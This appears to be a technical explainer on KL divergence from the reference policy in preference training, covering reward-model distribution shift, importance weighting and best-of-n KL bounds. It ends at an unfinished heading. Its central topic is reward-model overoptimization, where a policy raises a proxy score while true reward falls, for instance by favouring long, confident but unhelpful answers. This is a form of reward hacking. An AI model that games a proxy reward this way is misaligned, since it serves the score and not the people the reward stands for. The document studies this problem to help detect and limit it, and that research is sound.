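# KL divergence from the reference policy as a measure of distribution shift

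## What does KL divergence from the reference policy measure?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. People who train language models mostly use it to measure how far a model has moved from the reference policy, a fixed earlier version of itself. This matters because later stages of training often push the model towards high scores from a second, learned model, and nobody has checked those scores on every kind of text. A rising KL is therefore a warning that the scores may be becoming unreliable.

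### Policies, preferences and reward models

A language model takes a prompt x and generates a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far and samples one token according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy.

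Training on human preferences starts from comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer. From thousands of such pairs, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single score, r(x, y). The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

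σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. Reward model error, the score minus the true reward, therefore has a definite size only when both are measured from the same zero point.

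*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling as two common ways to optimize against the finished reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. The kept responses have their own probability distribution, so best-of-n also defines a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

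Either method can optimize the reward model's score too far. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and past some point its score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores better with the reward model even on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects the goal, for instance because it favours long, confident answers that help nobody. This problem mainly affects preference training, since other stages of current training pipelines, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, don't need this kind of reward model.

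### From density ratio to KL

The reference policy, π_ref, is most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns to imitate good example responses. For any single response, the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the factor by which optimization has made that response more likely. The logarithm of this factor is the log-ratio. Sequence-level KL is the average log-ratio of whole responses, with the responses drawn from the optimized policy:

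KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π(·|x).

In practice developers also average over a set of prompts. Suppose, for a toy case, that a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | π_ref | π | Density ratio | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | −1.10 | −0.220 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.805 |

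The last column adds up to a KL of 0.585. A's log-ratio is negative because optimization made A less likely. But the average log-ratio over all responses is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical.

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Because KL is an average of logarithms, e^KL is the geometric mean of the probability ratio π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. In the toy case e^0.585 is about 1.8, so a response drawn from π is, in this sense, typically 1.8 times as likely under π as under π_ref. Real values are far larger. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application to language models, used policies that continued passages from books for about 24 tokens. One policy was steered to 6 nats and another to 10, which correspond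 to typical factors of about 400 and 22,000.

The order of the two policies matters. In the toy case, averaging log(π_ref/π) over responses drawn from π_ref gives 0.498 instead of 0.585. KL is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, although Lambert remarks that practitioners say "KL distance" anyway. When one distribution is fixed and the other is being optimized, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls the divergence *forward* KL if the fixed one comes first and *reverse* KL if the optimized one does. KL(π‖π_ref) is a reverse KL because π is the policy being optimized.

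The direction of the KL determines which changes increase it most. Reverse KL averages over the responses the optimized policy π produces, so it becomes large when π puts substantial probability on responses that π_ref almost never gives. It would be infinite if π_ref gave response C zero probability and π still produced it, but if π stopped producing A, A would drop out of the sum. Forward KL behaves the opposite way. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains for ordinary language-model training, it becomes infinite when the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data. Reverse KL is the more natural choice when the concern is the reward model, because the reward model has to score the responses π produces, not the ones it has stopped producing. Infinite values are mostly theoretical here, because language models compute token probabilities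 with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. The KL between two language models is therefore finite for responses of bounded length, though it can be very large.

### The KL-penalized objective

Developers also use KL as a brake during training. They choose the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets how much reward a given amount of movement must earn. In reinforcement learning, this means subtracting β times a response's log-ratio from its reward model score, and implementations usually spread that penalty over the tokens. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular form of regularization in such training as of 2026.

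The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason fits on one line: for each prompt the objective equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), and a KL is never below zero and reaches zero only at π = π*. (This second KL runs to the ideal policy π*, and is a different quantity from the penalty.)

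The toy policy above is such an optimum if the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1.10 and 2.71 and β is 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 3 and 15. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and dividing by their sum, 3, gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Halving β raises C's probability to 87% and the KL to 1.70 nats. As β approaches zero, C's probability approaches 1 and the KL approaches log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the largest KL that concentrating on C can produce when π_ref gives it a probability of 0.1.

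Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the top-scoring response, even if the reward function is perfect. So there is a case for the penalty even without reward model error, because it preserves variety and fluency.

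Actual training only approximates π*. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the estimated optimum on a task with a known reward. The policies fell clearly short after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could finish at quite different KLs. To make runs comparable, they let β vary, raising it slightly whenever the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. A fixed β sets only how heavily KL is penalized, so the developer still has to measure the KL that a run reaches.

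### How KL came to stand for distance from the data

KL penalties on sequence models predate this use of reward models. Ziegler and colleagues took theirs from earlier work by Jaques and others, and gave several reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and, in their style tasks, where people judged only the style, keeps the text coherent and on topic. It also stops the policy "from moving too far from the range where r is valid."

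That last reason made sense in their setup. They sampled four continuations of each passage from the starting model, asked people to pick the best, and fitted the reward model to those choices. They also used the starting model as the reference policy, so KL measured how far the policy had moved from the model that produced the reward model's training samples. If the policy moved far, they warned, there would be "a large distributional shift" between the samples the reward model was fitted on and the samples it had to score.

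Later papers repeated the argument. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the KL term to prevent collapse onto a narrow set of outputs and to keep the policy's summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data, which they described as "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries." In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues wrote that the constraint keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. A reward model's test accuracy, like that of other statistical models, describes only the kind of data it was tested on. Developers test it on held-out comparisons, which normally come from the same pool as the training comparisons, so they have no measure of its accuracy on other kinds of responses unless they collect new labels.

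KL divergence was first a penalty that kept the policy close to the reference, and it later also became a measure of how far the policy had moved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al.) plots true reward against KL, partly because KL rises steadily during reinforcement learning and has an exact formula for best-of-n. The choice also had a good deal to do with convention. In the discussion under the paper's LessWrong post, a co-author wrote: "We mostly used KL divergence just because this is what prior works use."

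To read a KL value as a gauge of reward model error, one has to accept three links.

KL divergence from π_ref is a good proxy for distance from the reward model's training distribution, μ, only if π_ref resembles μ. Here μ is the distribution of prompts and responses from which the labelled comparisons came. When Ziegler and colleagues collected all their labels before optimization, the responses in μ came from π_ref. A developer who downloads a reward model trained on responses from other language models can still compute KL from π_ref precisely, but the result doesn't show how far π_ref was from μ.

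KL does not measure the reward model's error, because the true reward is not part of its definition. If people actually dislike response C in the toy example, its score of 2.71 is a mistake, but the optimized policy and its KL of 0.585 nats stay the same. Whether error grows with KL is an empirical question, and Stiennon and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Their larger reward model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with labelers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%), so it remained fairly accurate outside its training data. On Reddit summaries, however, it was biased towards length. When labelers improved a summary with a small edit that also shortened it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This error occurs close to the training data,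 so a policy can encounter it without moving far from the reference policy.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so a reported KL is an estimate from a finite sample of them. It may also be given per token rather than per response. For a 200-token response, 0.4 nats per token is 80 nats in total.

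## Is distance from the reference policy also distance from the reward model's training data?

In Ziegler and colleagues' work, distance from the reference policy roughly matched distance from the reward model's training data, because the reference policy generated the labelled responses. Many current reward models are instead trained on responses from other language models or from people. For these reward models, the KL from π_ref can greatly understate the distance from the training data, or overstate it.

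### The correction term

What matters for the reward model is KL(π‖μ), where μ(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x in the labelled data. A short identity connects it to the reported KL. For any single response,

log(π/μ) = log(π/π_ref) + log(π_ref/μ),

because π_ref cancels. Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π gives

KL(π‖μ) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[log(π_ref/μ)].

The last term is a correction to the reported KL. It is positive when the responses that the optimized policy favours are rarer in the labelled data than in π_ref's output, and negative when they are more common. The correction has no upper limit, but a negative one can at most cancel the reported KL, since KL(π‖μ) is never below zero.

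Take the earlier toy case, where π_ref gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and π gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The reported KL is 0.585 nats whatever the reward model learned from. The distance from the data depends heavily on it:

| Labelled data | μ for A, B, C | KL(π_ref‖μ), before optimization | Correction | KL(π‖μ), after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from π_ref | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.585 |
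| Rich in C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.277 | −0.555 | 0.030 |
| Almost without C | 0.699, 0.3, 0.001 | 0.369 | +2.272 | 2.857 |

If the data is rich in C, optimization brings the policy closer to it, and the distance falls from 0.277 to 0.030 while the reported KL rises from 0 to 0.585. If the data contains almost no C, the policy's final distance from it is nearly five times the reported KL. The correction also changes during training because it is an average over the policy's current responses, so a developer can't measure it once at the start and add it to every later reading.

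### Who writes the labelled responses

In the simplest case, the reference policy generates all the responses in the reward model's training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sampled 278,496 pairs from the fine-tuned model that then served as their reference policy. The match was still imperfect because they sampled the pairs at a temperature of 1.0 but the responses during optimization at 0.7, and the lower temperature shifts probability towards the likelier tokens.

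Sampling settings can make the distance from π_ref to the reward model's training data infinite. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists a "top-p" of 0.9 for generating responses and 1.0 during optimization. At 0.9, a model samples only from the smallest set of next tokens that holds 90% of the probability. Many responses that π_ref gives under ordinary sampling can therefore never appear in the data, so KL(π_ref‖μ) is infinite before optimization begins. This reflects KL's sensitivity to zeros more than any failure of the reward model, because an occasional unusual word probably doesn't distort its scores.

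Other pipelines take responses from successive versions of the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes one that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, so the labelled responses follow the policy as it changes. The paper uses a simulator in place of human annotators. If a developer also keeps the older comparisons, μ becomes a mixture of several checkpoints.

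Many datasets used to train reward models contain responses from models unrelated to the policy. PRISM, which Liu, Shi and Sun use as their running example, holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on responses from 21 language models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training pipeline for reasoning models whose reward model was trained on 82,000 response pairs. About 50,000 came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For the rest, the developers took good responses from DeepSeek-V3 and bad ones from a stronger version of it, for instance by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt. They explain that the pairs would otherwise have been too easy for the reward model to tell apart. None of these in-house responses came from the policy being trained.

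Some preference data doesn't come from a language model. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses answers that people wrote on Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive forum and on StackExchange. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model whose training pool of about 109,000 public pairs includes programs with deliberately inserted bugs. For the reinforcement learning stage, its developers kept 5,000 pairs that an earlier version of the reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Such filtering changes μ again, because the reward model then learns mostly from borderline cases.

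Nobody can compute the correction for several of these sources, because it requires μ(y|x) for the policy's current responses and there is no probability function to evaluate for a StackExchange user. A developer who downloads a finished reward model without knowing which models supplied its data can't compute the correction either.

### When the data is a mixture

Pooled data is less of a problem than it may seem, provided that one of its sources is close to the policy. Suppose model m wrote a share c of the responses to each prompt. Then μ(y|x) is at least c·π^(m)(y|x) for every response, because the other sources can only add probability. Dividing π by both sides, taking logarithms and averaging over π gives

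KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π‖π^(m)) + log(1/c).

A 10% share therefore adds at most 2.3 nats, and a 1% share at most 4.6. If 21 models contributed equally, each share would add at most 3.0 nats. The bound holds for every source, so the developer can use whichever gives the lowest total. If π_ref is one of the sources, the distance from the data is at most the reported KL plus log(1/c). It may be far lower, because other sources may cover the policy's responses better.

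The bound assumes that the share holds for each prompt. If a model wrote 10% of a dataset but answered only coding questions, the bound doesn't apply to medical questions. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, even though a 10% share of 1,000 comparisons is only 100 examples.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) varied this share across five reward models, sampling pairs from the initial policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. The remaining prompts kept their pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. If the assignment was random, a policy's KL from the training data exceeds its KL from the initial policy by at most 0.29 nats at 75% and 1.39 nats at 25%. At 0%, KL from the initial policy places no bound on KL from the training data, yet its value would be the same in all five cases. The paper also reports each reward model's accuracy separately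 for responses from the initial policy and from UltraFeedback, which is a more direct check than any KL.

Theoretical work sometimes defines π_ref and μ as the same distribution. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the data to come from a mixture of policies, but they call that mixture π_ref and measure the KL penalty from it. In practice, the penalty is usually measured from a single model, and their results then apply only if that model approximates the mixture well.

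### Prompts

The reward model's training distribution includes prompts as well as responses. Let ρ be the distribution of prompts during optimization and ρ_label the distribution of prompts in the labelled comparisons. The chain rule for KL splits the total distance into a part for prompts and a part for responses:

KL(ρπ‖ρ_label μ) = KL(ρ‖ρ_label) + E_{x∼ρ}[KL(π(·|x)‖μ(·|x))].

The reported KL compares π and π_ref on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure how those prompts differ from the ones in the reward model's training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this difference prompt shift, and gives the example of a reward model that learns from prompts in one domain and then labels responses in another.

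Suppose coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts and half of the optimization prompts, and the prompts are otherwise the same. The prompt part of the divergence is then 0.5·log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. It is already present before the first training step, when the reported KL is zero, and it stays constant during training because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. It would also look negligible next to a sequence-level KL of 50 nats, even though the reward model has seen few examples of the coding questions that make up half of the prompts it now scores.

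There is some evidence that prompt shift matters in practice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models with decent scores on the paper's benchmark mostly raised that average to around 60, but those trained only on the Skywork dataset did significantly worse when the optimization prompts came from a different collection. Skywork differs from that collection in its responses as well as its prompts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompt shift.

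The drop was larger still when the reward model had started from a different language model than the policy. No measure of distance between π and μ can capture this, since two reward models can be trained on identical data and differ only in the network they started from. Yet benchmark accuracy still correlated strongly (0.87) with how well 113 reward models could pick the best of 16 responses. Best-of-16 keeps the policy within 2 nats of the reference, so these mismatches may matter mostly after the policy has moved further. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model into their own pipeline instead of downloading the model.

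*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse guide to which reward model would improve a policy most than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. RewardBench 2 accuracy was even negatively correlated with policy improvement.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues start from the fact that a reward model only approximates human judgement. No choice of parameters makes it right everywhere, so training picks the parameters that fit best where the data is dense. After the policy moves, different parameters would fit its responses better, but training would not find them even with unlimited data from the policy that produced the original responses. A developer who knows how likely that old policy was to give each labelled response can, in principle, correct for the policy's movement without new labels.

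Their remedy is importance weighting, in which each comparison counts in proportion to how much likelier it has become. If ℓ is the reward model's loss on a pair (y₁, y₂), then

E[ℓ] over pairs from π = E[w·ℓ] over pairs from π_ref,

w = π(y₁|x)·π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x)·π_ref(y₂|x)).

The weight is the product of the two density ratios. The probability of the prompt cancels because both policies receive the same prompts, and the probability of the label cancels because an annotator's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

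These weights are hard to use in practice because they can be very large. At a KL of 20 nats, a typical response from π has a density ratio of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and a pair of them has a weight of e⁴⁰. A few comparisons would outweigh all the rest. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

In their language-model experiments, they therefore capped the weights at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. This makes the weights almost equal. A pair can gain at most 0.23% in weight, and a pair that has become e⁴⁰ times less likely loses only about 4%.

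The full method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model on the same comparisons with new weights, moves the KL reference to the current policy, and repeats. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests, with a larger "gold" reward model used in place of human judges. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

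| Task and policy | Standard training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages results over more than one random seed; it uses three. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and acted as the judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

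It is less clear that the weights produced these gains. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The comparison has no run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of reweighting from that of retraining. The evidence for the weights is stronger in a small demonstration where actions are points on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. With the raw weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

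When the current policy replaces the reference policy during training, the KL resets to zero, but the reward model's labelled responses stay the same. After several resets, the policy can therefore be far from the reward model's data even if the KL was small at every stage.

The main limitation, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method needs the data policy's probability for every labelled response. This rules out human-written answers and most public pools of responses. A related method, Weighted Preference Optimization, avoids the requirement by using only the current policy's probability as the weight, but this correction is right only if the data policy gave all responses equal probability.

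### Collecting new comparisons

The more direct remedy is to label the policy's new responses. Wolf and colleagues simulated this over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of annotators. In each round they sampled responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled them, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. In their main comparison, every round restarted from the same fine-tuned model, so KL values were comparable across rounds.

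This makes the experiment a good test of whether KL from π_ref is enough. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same KLs, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest comparisons and had no more of them than in round one. The reference policy and the KL were the same in both rounds, and the main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses.

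Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The larger dataset is surely part of the reason, since a fixed-size sample from all rounds did less well. The mixture bound may explain why the older data does little harm. With four equal rounds, each supplies 25% of the data, so the policy is at most 1.4 nats further from the pooled data than from the nearest round's data. Pooled data also covers both the early part of each run, when the policy is still close to its starting point, and the later part.

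Gains faded after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier than restarting, because a policy that had overoptimized seldom recovered.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with the gold model's using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of samples. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean zero and variance one, and then computed

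MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)],

where r and r′ are scores from the learned reward model, s and s′ are gold scores, and k is a similarity that is high when two scores are close. The result is zero when the two distributions of scores are identical. In every round it fell at first, as the policy approached the responses in the reward model's training data, and rose again at high KL. The rise was fastest in round one. This resembles the toy case with data rich in C, where a growing KL from the reference at first means a shrinking distance from the data.

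However, MMD compares scores, not responses, so it does not estimate KL(π‖μ). It also ignores which response received which score. A reward model that ranked the responses in reverse order could still have an MMD of zero if the gold scores were spread symmetrically around their mean.

Fresh labels are expensive, so recent methods try to update the reward model more cheaply. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes feeding the policy's hidden states, its internal representations of the text, into the reward model so that the scores can adapt as the policy shifts. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that trains itself on groups of responses from the current policy. This self-training brings the reward model's data closer to the policy but adds no human judgements of the new responses, so errors that the original labels didn't reveal may remain.

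## What happens to true reward as KL grows?

In most experiments, true reward first rises with KL and then falls. The KL at which it peaks depends on the reward model, the policy and the optimization method, so the peak from one setup can't be used as a KL limit for another.

### The gold reward model experiment

Human labels for every point on a plot of true reward against KL would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. They generated 100,000 comparisons by taking two of the policy's responses to the same instruction and labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred. After holding back 10% of the comparisons for validation, they used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter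 policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

This design avoids two problems in interpreting KL. The reference policy wrote the labelled responses, so KL from it roughly measures distance from the reward model's training data. The researchers also put each reward model's scores on a comparable scale and shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero. The gap between the proxy and gold scores is therefore the average reward model error.

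### Where the peaks lie

Gao and colleagues express their results in terms of d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance when a policy has moved only a little. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both are fitted, and their values differ between methods and reward models. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

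The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d, which gives log d = α/β − 1. The rest follows by substitution:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

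In reinforcement learning, the KL at which true reward peaks is very sensitive to α/β because it depends exponentially on that ratio. When α/β is 3, the peak is at 55 nats, and lowering β by 10% moves it to 106 nats. The same change moves a best-of-n peak by only 23%. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore shift the reinforcement learning peak a long way, and a small error in the fit can misplace it by as much.

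Reward model error starts to build up well before the peak. In these experiments the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line was not a precise fit. If it grows as γd, the average error under best-of-n is

γd − d(α − βd) = (γ − α)d + βd².

One part of the error grows with √KL and the other with KL itself. At the peak, βd² equals α²/(4β), which is the entire true gain. So if γ is at least as large as α, the proxy score overstates the improvement by a factor of two or more at the very point where true reward is highest. The following table uses made-up values (α = 1, β = 0.25, γ = 1.2):

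| KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 (peak) | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 3.60 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 4.80 | 0 | 4.80 |

True reward is the same at 1 nat and at 9 nats, but the error is more than six times as large at 9.

Some of this error would arise without any distribution shift. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings only

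Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, this is two thirds of a point. But the gold score would still keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute its eventual fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This is an inference from the shape of the curve, and they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

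The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This extrapolation is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, since d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, so it can't be right near there, and the researchers preferred it to alternatives such as d(α − β log(1 + d)) because it extrapolated better.

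The curves average over many instructions, and a single instruction can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000 it was one about a pothole (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it too is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

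### The KL of best-of-n sampling

A simple formula gives the KL of best-of-n from n alone. For any response, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If every response has its own score and a tiny probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π_ref. The best of n samples has a u below t only if all n samples do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Its density is therefore n·u^(n−1). This is also the density ratio, because the density under π_ref is 1, and it can never exceed n. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses:

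KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n when u has density n·u^(n−1).

This formula is only an upper bound on the KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers have treated it as exact. Their simplest example has two responses, each with a probability of one half, and one scores higher than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n samples produce it, so its probability is 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better response approaches 1, which is twice its original value. The true KL therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for the earlier toy case, where π_ref gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and C scores highest.

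| n | Formula | True KL, two equally likely responses | True KL, responses A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The formula fails here because it treats all n samples as different responses, whereas repeated samples of the same response add no new options to choose from. The formula gives the exact KL between the two distributions of u, but several values of u can correspond to the same response, and merging outcomes can lower a KL but never raise it.

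The gap between the formula and the true KL depends on how likely individual responses are. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and a δ of one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats, so the formula is practically exact for long, open-ended answers. But if the top-scoring response has a substantial probability ε, the true KL levels off at log(1/ε). Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on a few hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, a Google language model. For prompts with an obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already noticeably too high at an n of about 20. The test used the response's own likelihood as the reward, which favours common answers and probably makes the gap larger than an ordinary reward model would.

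A developer can get closer to the true KL by recording ε, the probability that π_ref gives the selected response. The average of

log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

is also an upper bound, but it levels off when the true KL does. For rare responses it is too high by almost one nat, and Beirami and colleagues propose a refined version that removes this excess.

The gap matters when a plot compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because the KL values for best-of-n come from the formula, while those for reinforcement learning are measured. The formula overstates the KL of best-of-n, so its points appear too far to the right. If half of the prompts have two equally likely answers and the other half are open-ended, the average KL at n = 1,000 is 3.3 nats, but the plot would show 5.9. As Beirami and colleagues point out, published curves therefore understate how much best-of-n achieves for a given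 KL. The curves also place the best-of-n peak at too high a KL, so a developer who used that peak as a limit for another method would let the policy move too far from the reference.

The formula is still commonly used. *APLOT* (2025) uses it to set a KL range from 0 to 5 nats. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons, and uses the formula up to n = 8,192, or 8 nats.

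### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and its gold score also peaked at a much higher KL. The error in the formula can't explain this, since correcting it would widen the difference.

Their explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 50 nats would take about 10²² samples per prompt. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

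Much of the KL from reinforcement learning must come from changes that do little to raise the proxy score. The ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same KL, so it gains at least as much per nat as best-of-n. In small worked examples, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between KL and win rate. So a trained policy that gains much less per nat than best-of-n is far from the ideal policy at that KL.

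Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold score against proxy score instead of KL. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak gold score. A developer who stopped reinforcement learning at the KL where best-of-n peaks would have missed most of this gain.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Within one method, though, they found clean curves against KL that they could extrapolate.

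### What moves the peak

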